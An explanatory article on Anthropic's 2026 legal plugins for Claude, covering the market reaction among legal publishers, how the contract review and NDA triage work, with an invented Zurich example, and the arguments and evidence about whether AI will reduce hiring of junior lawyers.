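# Anthropic's February 2026 legal plugin and the job outlook for lawyers

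## The February 2026 release and how legal careers begin

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, released a plugin for legal work. The plugin is a set of instructions, commands and connections to other software that lets Claude do some of the work of a company's legal department, such as reviewing contracts. It runs in Claude Cowork, a desktop application in which Claude carries out multi-step office tasks using the user's own files and programs. The industry calls such a system an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. Within days, shares of the large legal publishers fell sharply and a debate began over whether AI would take over the work young lawyers start on. The Swiss broadcaster SRF put that question to law students.

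The legal plugin was one of eleven that Anthropic published together. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists it beside plugins for sales, finance, marketing and biology research, and describes it in one line as a tool to "Review documents, flag risks, and track compliance". Anthropic made the files public for anyone to read and change, and offered the feature to all paying users as a research preview, an early version still being tested. Cowork itself was less than three weeks old. Anthropic's *Release notes* date its first preview to 12 January, for Apple computers only. Each plugin was stored on one person's machine, and a legal department had no built-in way to share one among its staff. The product was so new that experience with it cannot have caused the market moves of the following week.

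Anthropic released the legal plugin on 30 January 2026, though some accounts give dates as late as 3 February. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) appeared on 30 January, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says New Cowork Plugins Tailor Claude to Specific Job Functions* cites Anthropic's blog post of that same Friday, and Kenneth Li (2026), a Reuters journalist, gives the date for the legal plugin in particular. Many people first heard of the plugin when the shares fell on 3 February, which probably explains the confusion. The 24 February entry on Cowork plugins in Anthropic's release notes records a later step, the addition of a plugin marketplace and controls for administrators.

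The sell-off came on Tuesday 3 February. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) by Reuters, a news agency that belongs to the same company. Britain's RELX lost 14%, Wolters Kluwer of the Netherlands about 13%, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, 19.7%. Aditya Soni of Reuters reported later that month that software and services shares worldwide had lost $830 billion in value over six trading days. Shares recovered some of the loss on 24 February, when Anthropic announced partnerships with LegalZoom, the legal AI company Harvey and the software firm Intapp. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) described this as a signal to investors that Anthropic would work alongside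 existing legal software. Anthropic also named Thomson Reuters as a company that used its technology, and Thomson Reuters announced that its own AI assistant, CoCounsel, had reached one million users. Thomson Reuters shares rose more than 11%, their biggest daily gain since 2009, but were still down more than 30% for the year. On 12 May Anthropic added twelve more legal plugins, which it announced in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), and RELX and Wolters Kluwer slipped again, by as much as 2.7% and 2.1% according to Stockopedia's *European data, IT stocks lag as Anthropic move, AI concerns weigh*.

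All of this measures what investors feared for publishers, not what will happen to lawyers. A share price reflects the profits investors expect from one company. Thomson Reuters' profits would shrink if law firms dropped its software for Anthropic's, even if every lawyer kept their job, and might well grow if it sold firms a tool that let them manage with half as many beginners. The one real link between publishers' profits and lawyers' jobs is that publishers often charge by the number of users. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the asset manager Schroders quoted by Reuters, pointed out that AI threatens this model if it lets businesses do more with fewer staff.

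The fall looks too large even as a measure of the threat to legal publishing. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* noted that the plugin has nothing to do with legal research, the core of the legal business at Thomson Reuters and RELX, and that RELX and Wolters Kluwer earn only 10% to 13% of their operating profit from law. RELX lost a bigger share of its market value in one day than its legal business contributes to its profit, which suggests that investors sold because of a much broader worry about AI. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, told Li that the reaction showed "anxiety and not fundamentals". He has an interest in saying so, but the company's sales have so far supported him. The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) reported that its revenue rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026 and that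 it raised its growth forecast for the year.

### From university to the first job

Evidence about lawyers' jobs has to come from the jobs themselves, and lawyers start them late. A future lawyer earns a university degree, then in most countries works for a time under supervision, and passes an exam set by the state or the profession. Countries differ in how they arrange these stages and, more importantly for a beginner, in who decides the number of training places.

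| | University | Practical training before qualification | Final examination | Who offers the training places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Bachelor (3 years) and master (1½ to 2 years) in law | Internship of at least one year, longer in some cantons | Cantonal bar examination | Law firms, courts, public authorities |
| Germany | About five years of law, ending with the first state examination | Two years, the *Referendariat*, in courts, public authorities and law firms | Second state examination | The federal states |
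| United States | Bachelor in any subject (4 years), then law school (3 years) | None in nearly all states | State bar examination | Nobody; beginners learn in their first job |
| England and Wales (solicitors) | Degree in any subject, or an equivalent | Two years of qualifying work experience | Solicitors Qualifying Examination, in two parts | Law firms and other employers |

Swiss federal law requires at least a law degree, a year's internship and an examination for admission to the bar. Within those limits, each canton sets the length of the internship and the form of the examination. Candidates can start the internship with a bachelor's degree but need a master's to be admitted. Many Swiss law graduates never take the bar examination and instead work for banks, insurers or the public administration.

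If law firms hire fewer beginners, some graduates in England may be unable to qualify, because solicitors need two years of work experience. Swiss graduates face the same obstacle, but it is less severe because courts and authorities also offer internships. German graduates still get a place in the *Referendariat*, since the state runs it and pays an allowance, so they notice the shortage only two years later, when they look for a post. American graduates already have a licence when they look for a post, and often large student debts. The same cut in hiring would therefore show up at different points in each country's statistics, and in Germany with a delay.

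After the examination, lawyers go to firms, courts, companies or public offices. The term "junior lawyer" covers trainees and qualified lawyers in their first years of practice. In a law firm their usual title is associate, which means an employed lawyer who is not a partner (a co-owner of the firm). The role of young lawyers in courts varies by country. Germany appoints judges soon after the second state examination, while England appoints experienced practitioners. Swiss courts employ young lawyers as clerks who draft judgments, and many American judges hire graduates for a year or two.

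Anthropic aimed its first legal plugin, released in February 2026, at companies' own legal departments. These departments often prefer people who have already spent some years in a firm, so many of them have no beginner for the plugin to replace. The plugin would affect beginners mostly indirectly, because a company that handles more contracts itself sends fewer of them to its law firm, which leaves the firm's associates with less to do.

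### What junior lawyers do, and how firms earn from it

The work that firms traditionally give to beginners falls mostly under four headings:

- Document review. In a lawsuit or an internal investigation, somebody has to go through thousands of emails and files and mark which ones bear on the case and which ones the client may keep confidential.
- Legal research. A partner asks whether a client can get out of a lease, say, and the associate looks for the statutes, court decisions and commentaries that bear on it and writes a memo.
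- First drafts of contracts, letters and court submissions, which a senior lawyer then corrects, sometimes beyond recognition.
- Due diligence, the examination of a company before somebody buys it. Associates read its leases, loans and supply contracts in search of trouble, for instance a clause that lets an important customer leave if the owner changes.

The mix of work that junior lawyers do depends on the country. American and English courts require the parties to a lawsuit to give each other relevant documents, which creates enormous amounts of document review. Swiss and German civil procedure has no comparable general duty, so beginners in Zurich or Frankfurt do less document review, mainly in investigations and cross-border disputes. Forecasts based on the document review done by American associates therefore apply only partly to Switzerland and Germany.

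Large commercial firms mostly charge for this work by the hour. Each lawyer has an hourly rate, which rises with seniority, and records time in small units, often six minutes. The firm removes time that the client is unlikely to accept, then bills the remaining hours at the lawyer's rate. Beginners have the most time removed, since some clients object to paying for their training. Firms also offer fixed fees for routine matters, and in Germany a statutory scale ties many fees to the amount in dispute.

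Hourly billing explains why firms want junior lawyers in the first place. An associate on a salary brings in money for the partners as soon as the paid hours exceed what the associate costs:

surplus per associate = hours billed × hourly rate × share that clients pay − cost of the associate

In an example with invented round figures, an associate bills 1,800 hours a year at $400, clients pay 90% of that, and salary, office and support cost the firm $400,000. The associate brings in $648,000, leaving a surplus of $248,000. The firm breaks even at about 1,100 billed hours. The surplus per partner depends on leverage, which is the number of junior lawyers per partner. Each partner earns $248,000 from junior lawyers' work at a leverage of one and $744,000 at a leverage of three. Much of a large firm's profit can come from this surplus.

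On the same figures, if software takes over 300 of the 1,800 hours billed by the hour and the firm finds no other paid work to fill them, revenue per associate drops by $108,000. Hours fall by a sixth, but the surplus falls by more than two fifths. Under a fixed fee the firm gains instead, because the client pays the same for work that takes 300 fewer hours, and the firm can use that time for other clients or employ fewer people. The way a firm bills therefore affects whether it gains from a faster tool, but doesn't determine what it then does with its associates.

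Most law firms are small, in Switzerland as elsewhere, and a practice of three partners and one associate does not depend on leverage. But the big commercial firms hire graduates in cohorts, and their leverage makes entry-level hiring sensitive to small changes in how many associates they want. Associates regularly leave for companies, courts or other firms, and new graduates replace them. A firm with 100 partners and a leverage of three has 300 associates. If a fifth of them leave each year, it hires 60 beginners. If the partners then decide that 270 associates are enough, a cut of a tenth, the firm hires 30 beginners that year instead of 60, without dismissing anyone. In later years, with a fifth of 270 leaving, it hires 54. To students who graduate in the year of the cut, a modest, permanent change in the number of lawyers a firm wants can therefore look like the collapse of the entry-level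 market.

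## How Claude's legal plugin reviews a contract

The plugin that unsettled investors is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the guide to the files on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists five commands and six skills. A command is an action that the user starts by typing its name, such as /review-contract. A skill is a written method, a few pages long, that Claude consults when a task requires it. Another file connects Claude to programs a legal department may already use, such as Slack for messages, Box for stored documents and Microsoft 365 for email and calendars. These connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software.

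The folder contains text files, with no new AI model and hardly any software. Anthropic's *Knowledge Work Plugins*, which describes the whole collection, lists the contents as "markdown and JSON, no code". Both are plain-text formats. The plugin uses the same Claude that subscribers already had, and a patient lawyer could have typed similar instructions into it a week earlier. People who think the stock market overreacted can point out that AI's abilities did not change on 30 January.

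The plugin's simplicity, though, was bad news for some software companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to vendors whose product is little more than a wrapper around another company's model. If a few pages of free instructions do much of what such a vendor sells, its customers may go straight to Anthropic. *What Anthropic's new legal solution signals for in house counsel* (Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage, 2026), published by the Australian law firm Allens, called the plugin one of the first signs that a major AI company explicitly wants legal customers.

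### Contract review

The user types /review-contract and supplies the contract as a file, a link or pasted text. Claude asks which side the user is on, when the deal has to close and what deserves special attention. It then looks for the playbook, the organisation's written rules on which contract terms it accepts, negotiates or refuses.

The playbook is also a text file, and Anthropic supplies a sample. Its standard position on limitation of liability, the clause that caps what one party can owe the other, is a cap equal to 12 months of fees. Anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, but a senior lawyer or an outside firm has to look at unlimited liability. Other entries include data protection, ownership of intellectual property, and termination. If a company has no playbook, Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill* has Claude offer to help write one. Claude can also use general commercial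 standards instead, but must then label the review as based on them.

Claude reads the whole contract before it flags anything, because clauses affect each other. An unlimited promise to cover the other side's losses, for instance, may matter less if another clause caps total liability. Only then does it compare the clauses with the playbook one at a time and give each a colour:

- Green means that the clause matches the standard position, comes close to it or improves on it. Claude notes it and moves on.
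- Yellow means that the clause misses the standard position but stays within a negotiable range. Claude writes replacement wording and a fallback in case the other side refuses, and estimates what accepting the clause would cost the business.
- Red means that the clause falls outside the acceptable range or hits an escalation trigger. Claude explains the risk, offers wording that is usual in the market and recommends who should decide.

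For a customer using the sample playbook, a liability cap of 12 months of fees is green, 6 months is yellow and no cap is red. A cap of 18 months is also green because a higher cap benefits the customer. The supplier would see 18 months as a concession, so Claude has to know which side it is working for.

Claude produces a list of proposed changes, which lawyers call redlines. Each one quotes the current wording and gives the new wording, a reason that can be shown to the other side, a priority and a fallback. Claude sorts the changes into those the company must win, those it would strongly prefer to win, and those it can trade away. Anthropic's sample workflow ends with the user sharing this analysis with colleagues. The user decides which yellow points to press, while red points need a senior lawyer, an outside firm or the responsible manager.

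Whoever writes the playbook therefore makes many of the legal judgements before a contract arrives, such as deciding that six months of fees is tolerable and five is not. The review itself is largely careful comparison, which a partner could hand to a new associate with a page of instructions. The exception is the final step, in which Claude considers whether the contract as a whole shares out the risks fairly. Anthropic devotes a single line to that step, after several pages on individual clauses.

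### NDA triage

In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), companies promise to keep each other's information secret, usually before they discuss a deal. Legal departments receive many NDAs, and most are similar. NDA triage means sorting them into those the company can sign and those a lawyer must read.

Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* lists ten groups of checks, from the definition of confidential information to the governing law. Its colour rating applies to the whole document instead of a single clause.

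| Result | When it applies | Next step | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The NDA meets all ten conditions on Anthropic's list | Signature under the company's usual signing rules | Same day |
| Yellow | At least one minor deviation, such as secrecy for seven years after the agreement ends | A designated reviewer looks at the flagged points | 1–2 business days |
| Red | At least one serious problem, such as a ban on competing or a hidden transfer of intellectual property | Full legal review; nobody signs | 3–5 business days |

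The categories overlap in places. Some NDAs contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember. A narrow residuals clause is compatible with green but also appears on the yellow list. NDAs normally make an exception for information that the recipient developed independently. An NDA without it could be yellow, because it lacks one standard exception that is easy to add, or red, because Anthropic names this exception as critical. Claude has to choose in such cases, so a company that wants consistent answers should specify the category in its playbook.

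### An invented example

The companies, the NDA and the playbook in this example are invented. A hearing aid manufacturer in Zurich wants to discuss a joint project with a software company, which sends a two-page mutual NDA with four clauses. The manufacturer's lawyers have written a playbook for Swiss law. A sales manager who wants the NDA signed by Friday uploads it and types /triage-nda.

| Clause | What the NDA provides | Playbook rule | Result |
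|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidential information | Non-public information that one party gives the other for the project, with the five usual exceptions | Project information only; all five exceptions | Pass |
| 2. Use and return | Use for the project only; access for employees, contractors and advisers who need it and accept the same duty; return or destruction at the end, except for copies that the law requires | Access for employees, contractors and advisers; legally required copies may stay | Pass |
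| 3. Duration | Two years, with secrecy for seven years afterwards | Up to three years, with secrecy for up to five years afterwards | Flag |
| 4. Final provisions | Swiss law and the courts of Zurich; neither party may recruit the other's employees for 24 months | Swiss law and Swiss courts; no limits on recruiting | Fail |

The five exceptions in clause 1 cover information that is public or that the recipient already had, developed independently or lawfully received from someone else, as well as disclosures required by law. Clause 2 also meets its rule.

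Clause 3's seven-year period is two years too long but still within what the market accepts, and Anthropic uses this period as an example of yellow. If this were the only problem, a lawyer would take a quick look and probably ask for a change.

Clause 4 contains a harmless choice of law, but it also bans recruiting, which has nothing to do with secrecy. Anthropic puts such bans on the red list, and one red item makes the whole NDA red, even though half its clauses are fine.

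Claude now writes a report in the format of Anthropic's *triage-nda*. It begins with the parties, the type of NDA, its duration, its governing law and whether Claude used a playbook or the defaults. For each problem it then describes what is wrong, what could follow from it and how to fix it. The fixes could look like this:

- Clause 3: replace "seven years" with "five years".
- Clause 4: delete the sentence on recruiting. If the software company insists on it, use: "For twelve months after signature, neither party shall specifically approach the other party's employees. General job advertisements remain permitted."

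The fallback for clause 4 follows Anthropic's standard position, which allows a twelve-month ban on targeted approaches if the other side won't give way. The report ends with instructions not to sign the NDA and to send it to the company's lawyer with a short summary. It also suggests replying with the manufacturer's own standard NDA.

The lawyer now has to make a decision that can't be made from the playbook alone. A manufacturer that has just lost three engineers to a competitor might welcome a mutual ban on recruiting, but one that hopes to hire the software company's best developer would dislike even the softer version. Competition authorities also look at agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff, so the lawyer may want to delete the sentence whatever the sales manager and the engineers think.

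If the NDA had instead limited secrecy to five years and had not restricted recruiting, the plugin would have rated it green. The sales manager could then have had it signed that day without a lawyer reading it.

The outcome also depends on whether someone has adapted the rules to the country. Anthropic warns that the sample playbook reflects the law of Delaware, New York and California, and tells users elsewhere to rewrite it before relying on the analysis. In Switzerland and Germany, many ordinary NDAs contain a contractual penalty because the damage from a leak is hard to prove, but Anthropic's default checklist classes any penalty clause as red. A Swiss company that used the plugin unchanged might therefore have its lawyers read more NDAs than necessary.

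### Compliance checks, briefings and templated replies

The other functions deal with the office work around contracts. Anthropic's *Compliance Skill* focuses on privacy law, particularly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its Californian counterpart. It helps with agreements for suppliers that process personal data and with requests from people who want to see or delete what a company holds on them. Anthropic's *compliance-check* command is broader. The user describes a planned product feature or marketing campaign, and Claude lists the applicable rules, the approvals the company needs and the main risks. Lawyers must review the assessment, and Anthropic tells users to confirm current requirements with an authoritative source, because rules change often.

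Anthropic's *legal-risk-assessment* has Claude rate a problem's severity and likelihood, each from one to five, and combine the ratings into a risk score. The company can accept and monitor a low risk, but a critical one goes immediately to senior and outside lawyers.

Claude can prepare three kinds of briefing. For the daily one, Anthropic's *brief* has Claude check the connected email account for new contract requests, compliance questions and replies from the other side in negotiations. The lawyer gets a summary in the morning and decides what to do first. A topic briefing addresses one legal question, and an incident briefing gathers what the team needs when something has gone wrong. A related command, /vendor-check, takes a supplier's name and lists the agreements the company has with it and when they expire.

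For templated replies, the user names the type of inquiry and Claude fills in the company's template with the names, facts and deadlines. Anthropic's *Canned Responses Skill* covers seven categories, from data requests to insurance notices. Before writing anything, Claude checks a list of circumstances in which a standard letter would be a mistake. For example, it uses the template when a customer asks for personal data to be deleted, but not when the request comes from an employee in a dispute with the company. Letters from regulators, possible criminal liability and press interest also stop the process. In all these cases, Claude explains the problem, suggests who should take over and offers at most a draft for a lawyer to review. Subpoenas, which are orders to give evidence or hand over documents, always need a lawyer.

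### What the first version lacked

The most obvious gap was legal research. A user could ask for a briefing on a legal question, but none of the connections that Anthropic configured in advance gave Claude access to a database of statutes or court decisions. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, so a lawyer had to check every cited decision in another source.

A second weakness was that Anthropic gave conflicting instructions about when a lawyer must review the results. It warned that none of these functions gives legal advice and that a lawyer must check the results. *Legal*, Anthropic's product page, states that "All outputs should be reviewed by licensed attorneys." Yet Anthropic's rules for NDAs mark green with the note "No counsel review required". Taken literally, the warning would make triage largely pointless, since a lawyer who reads every NDA anyway saves little by having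 them sorted first. A sensible compromise would be for lawyers to approve the rules instead of each document, but the first version did not require that either. Without a playbook, Claude applied Anthropic's default rules, noted that it had done so, and could still return green.

### The twelve plugins of May 2026

Anthropic addressed both problems with the twelve plugins and more than 20 new connections it released on 12 May. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) described the new plugins as a move beyond the first version's generic contract review. Nine serve fields of legal practice, including employment, privacy, intellectual property and litigation. The other three are for law students, legal clinics in which students advise real clients, and lawyers who want to install instructions that others have written.

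The first plugin served company legal departments, while the new set extends well into law-firm work. According to Anthropic's *claude-for-legal*, the guide to the May release, the corporate plugin reviews the documents of a company that is up for sale and fills in a table with one row per document and a source for every cell. The litigation plugin drafts sections of court submissions and does a first review of the log of documents that a client wants to withhold as confidential. With the research connections, the set offers tools for all four of the traditional beginners' tasks, from document review to due diligence. Judging how well it does them requires tests of the output.

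Claude can now look up court decisions in CourtListener, a free collection of American case law, or in Westlaw if the user subscribes to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. It labels each citation from a research database with its source, and marks a citation that comes only from the model's training with "[verify]". These lookups work only if someone has connected the databases, many of which require a subscription. Coverage is strongest for American law, and the Westlaw tool can search up to three US jurisdictions at a time. Anthropic's May list also includes Legal Data Hunter, which has more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions, including EU law and supreme court decisions. The list does not include Swisslex or beck-online, where Swiss and German lawyers find much of their commentary literature.

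Anthropic also tightened the rules for NDAs. *NDA Review* no longer has default positions, so when the playbook has no rule on a term, Claude asks the user for one and records the answer for next time. Claude may rate an NDA green only if a lawyer has reviewed the company's positions on NDAs. Before signature, Claude also asks users who are not lawyers whether they have discussed the NDA with one. If they haven't, it writes a one-page summary for them to take to a lawyer. This closes most of the gap, although a user can still answer yes without having consulted anyone.

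Under the new rules, the invented NDA from Zurich would be at least yellow, because it imposes a duty beyond secrecy. It would be red if the manufacturer's playbook listed recruiting bans among the terms it never accepts. Claude would still propose deleting the ban and changing "seven" to "five". It would no longer write the softer twelve-month version, because Anthropic now limits NDA triage to simple edits and has Claude refer anything that needs new drafting to a lawyer. Anthropic therefore narrowed what Claude does in NDA triage, even though it greatly extended the range of legal work Claude takes on.

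Other changes save effort. Each plugin starts with a 10-to-20-minute interview, in which Claude asks how the team works and reads examples such as signed contracts, so a company no longer has to write its playbook from scratch. In Microsoft Word, Claude's edits appear as tracked changes, which a lawyer can accept or reject. Some of the tools run on a schedule, for instance to watch for contracts about to renew. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* quotes Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of the legal services company Lawtrades, who saw the release as a clear win for legal departments that are short of money.

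A lawyer must still review the plugin's work. Anthropic calls every output "a draft for attorney review" and leaves professional responsibility with the lawyer. *Claude for the legal industry*, Anthropic's guide for firms and legal departments, describes how the company's own legal department works this way. A privacy impact assessment, which examines what a new product does with personal data, used to take one of its lawyers about two hours and now takes thirty minutes. The time to compare and correct a contract fell from hours to minutes. Reviewing marketing texts now takes 24 hours instead of two or three days, and lawyers still read every blog post.

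These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and it doesn't give error rates or the number of documents behind them. In the same guide, Anthropic advises against starting with novel or high-stakes matters unless a person checks the work closely, and lists invented citations among the problems trial users should report. But if the figure for privacy assessments is even roughly right, a lawyer who could finish four in a working day can now finish sixteen. If the legal department still needs only four, that lawyer has six hours left for other work.

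## The case that entry-level legal jobs will shrink

Ethan Forrest, Anthropic's head of Product Legal, spoke to about fifty students at Stanford Law School on 15 January 2026, two weeks before the legal plugin came out. He said that AI now does most of the tasks of first- and second-year associates "better than most junior lawyers", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic lawyers predict AI automation for junior attorney work* (2026). He said associates at that stage mainly give senior lawyers "structured inputs", and "that's a machine's job now". He also said law schools were doing "a terrible job", and he blamed partners for burning young lawyers out on repetitive tasks instead of teaching them to argue, negotiate and write.

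The only time saving the newspaper reported from the event is modest by comparison. Claude saved Anthropic's legal team one hour per lawyer per day, or an eighth of an eight-hour day, on tasks such as tracking product launches and analysing spreadsheets. Little of that work resembles due diligence at a law firm. Forrest was also talking about what AI can do, not how many graduates firms will hire.

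### The forecasts and their deadlines

Forrest gave no timeline, but his chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and he named law among the professions at risk. In a BBC interview reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic CEO*, he singled out law-firm associates because document review is repetitive, even though every document is different.

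He repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay with a softer verb. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay as saying that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1 ...". This version is easier to fulfil because it also covers an associate who keeps the job but spends the day checking Claude's drafts.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline. In February 2026 he listed lawyers first among people who work at a computer and predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. His forecast was about tasks, and he did not say what would happen to the people who do them.

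| Date | Forecast | Period it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date has passed; US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 |
| January 2026 | Amodei: AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2027 to January 2031 | Open |
| February 2026 | Suleyman: AI will fully automate most computer tasks of lawyers and other office workers | February to August 2027 | Open |

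The early end of Amodei's first range is the only forecast date that has passed, and nothing like the forecast had happened by then. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, and he does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also found softer hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

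Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, complains in TaxProf Blog's *Muller: AI Is Not Yet Disrupting the Robust Job Market for Law School Graduates* that the claim goes viral again every few months and that its one-to-five-year window moves forward each time. His complaint is fair, since Amodei's essay restarted the window eight months after the interview. The original forecast can't be fully judged until May 2030.

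In May 2026 Amodei suggested that people whose work is 90% automated might fill their time with the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive, but a month later he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Even the more hopeful view gives new lawyers little reassurance, because growing demand for legal services could be good for partners and still bad for first-year associates whose document review has disappeared, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

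### From faster work to fewer hires

The executives mostly assert their conclusion. Laid out step by step, the argument for law firms goes like this:

1. Junior lawyers mostly read, compare, summarise and draft texts by rules that somebody else has set.
2. AI does this faster and more cheaply.
3. Clients will refuse to pay for a beginner's hours on work that a machine can do.
4. Firms will therefore hire fewer beginners.
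5. Partners' work is safe for longer, because clients pay partners for judgement on hard problems.

The description of junior work fits large American and English firms best, and fits firms in Zurich or Frankfurt less well because beginners there review fewer documents. The point about clients doesn't apply to Swiss courts or public authorities that take on trainees.

Barclay Blair of the law firm DLA Piper told Legalweek, an industry conference in New York, that with AI, due diligence on some types of financial contract now takes two hours instead of 15 to 20, and that zero is a realistic possibility. Engelland (2026), in *Move over, "Death of the billable hour"*, also describes a panel there that discussed how a client could trust AI to find what matters in 5,000 pages. The panel replied that until now an associate had read those pages, often one of the least experienced lawyers in the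 building. This is a fair point, because a partner has to check an associate's work too. AI can make mistakes and still replace the associate, provided that checking its output takes no longer and catches as much.

The evidence about clients is mixed. SCCA, Singapore's association of company lawyers, reports that nearly two thirds of corporate lawyers expect to rely less on outside firms, especially for routine matters. But Matthew Kohel, a partner at Saul Ewing, told Engelland that his firm sees no meaningful push from clients to abandon hourly billing. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI & The Law* reports that around 70% of top firms have licensed AI products like Harvey, but that day-to-day use is surprisingly low, partly because lawyers who bill by the hour gain little from working faster.

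But a faster tool cuts the associate hours a task needs however the firm bills for it, so the argument doesn't depend on clients rejecting hourly billing. Clients can force a reluctant firm to adopt AI by threatening to do the work themselves or give it to a faster competitor.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the step from saved hours to fewer hires. Saved hours lead to fewer hires only if firms don't fill them with other paid work, and Amodei concedes that they might. He said in May 2026 that "companies have a choice" between doing the same with fewer resources and doing more with the same. But even if cheaper legal work brings in more business, firms may not need more beginners. If the new business consists of routine contracts and research, AI can do that too, and the firm can grow without hiring anyone to do it. Beginners benefit only if the extra demand is for work that they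 do better than AI, or that clients insist on having a person do.

### Why hiring falls before anyone loses a job

Because associates leave regularly, a large firm that wants fewer of them can leave vacancies unfilled, which is cheaper than paying severance and doesn't frighten the colleagues who stay. The 2025 Axios article describes the same pattern in office work generally, in which employers first stop opening new jobs, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace people.

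The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from programming. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Every firm reviewed its contract with GitHub on a schedule fixed before Copilot launched, and firms with an early review tended to buy Copilot earlier. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms that differed mainly in their review date. Simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would have been misleading, because the early buyers were already hiring more people before Copilot existed.

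Among firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review, technical hiring fell by 29% after one year, from about 55 people a quarter to about 39. Departures did not rise. The average firm employed 8,000 people, so 16 fewer hires a quarter would barely change its headcount. Hiring of junior software engineers fell most, by roughly 40%, even though earlier experiments had found that novices gain most from AI on individual tasks. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady.

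It is uncertain how far this carries over to law. Programmers can test code by running it, but lawyers can't test a contract that way, so a law firm may need more people to catch AI's mistakes. Dillon also works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell in firms adopting AI, mainly because those firms hired more slowly. It also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who concluded that AI adoption was not the main driver of falling early-career employment in Denmark.

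Hiring cuts also take unusually long to show in law. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) reported in November 2025 that American firms were already deciding how many first-year associates they would want in autumn 2027. A few firms have since announced smaller intakes, but a partner who decided in February 2026 that the plugin justified hiring fewer associates could do little about the class that started that autumn.

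Muller draws the opposite conclusion from these long lead times. Firms are paying five-figure signing bonuses to students who won't start for another 30 months, and he thinks they wouldn't if they expected AI to take those jobs. According to a reply on the ContractsProf Blog, the bonus is like the price of an option. For $25,000 to $50,000, a firm secures the right to employ a graduate in 2028, and it can still back out because American firms can generally dismiss associates at will. That is possible, but firms don't usually bid up the price of an option they don't expect to use. The bonuses suggest that firms still want top graduates, but are little evidence of demand for the rest.

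### Fewer beginners, busy partners

Entry-level legal jobs could shrink even if AI doesn't replace experienced lawyers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "seniority-biased technological change" for technology that takes over entry-level tasks and makes expert judgement more valuable. A partner who now sends research to Claude instead of to two associates is still indispensable, and may earn more.

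Large firms' hiring plans give this case some support. In a survey by the bank Citi and the consultancy Hildebrandt, 86% of large firms planned to employ more associates through 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes. Law360's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* quotes the survey's explanation that firms will shift towards more senior associates, probably because of AI. Many of the other 65% may plan to hire as many beginners as before. But firms' expectations have changed quickly. A year earlier, 91% expected AI to leave their leverage unchanged through 2026. Now a quarter expect a change by 2027 and 63% by 2035.

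Lawyers' own worries follow the same pattern. *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI* (Colliander, 2026) reports on a Bloomberg Law survey of 1,082 lawyers, published in November 2026, in which 36% of younger associates feared that AI would take their jobs, compared with 16% of partners. These fears are weak evidence of what will happen, though associates do know what their daily work involves.

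The flaw in this arrangement is that senior associates start out as junior ones. A single firm can hire senior associates from its competitors instead of training its own, but if every firm does that, the supply eventually runs out. The shortage may lead firms to hire more junior associates again, but probably too late for the students who graduate in the meantime.

### Who gains from saying so

Anthropic sells the product that is supposed to do the work, so a prediction that AI will do half of all entry-level office work is also a prediction about its sales. CNN (2025) objected that Amodei "is also a salesman." When Forrest spoke, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, according to The Stanford Daily. Fortune (2026) noted that month that the company was still making large losses and had told investors it would break even by the end of 2028. Suleyman's employer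 also sells AI assistants for office workers, under the name Copilot.

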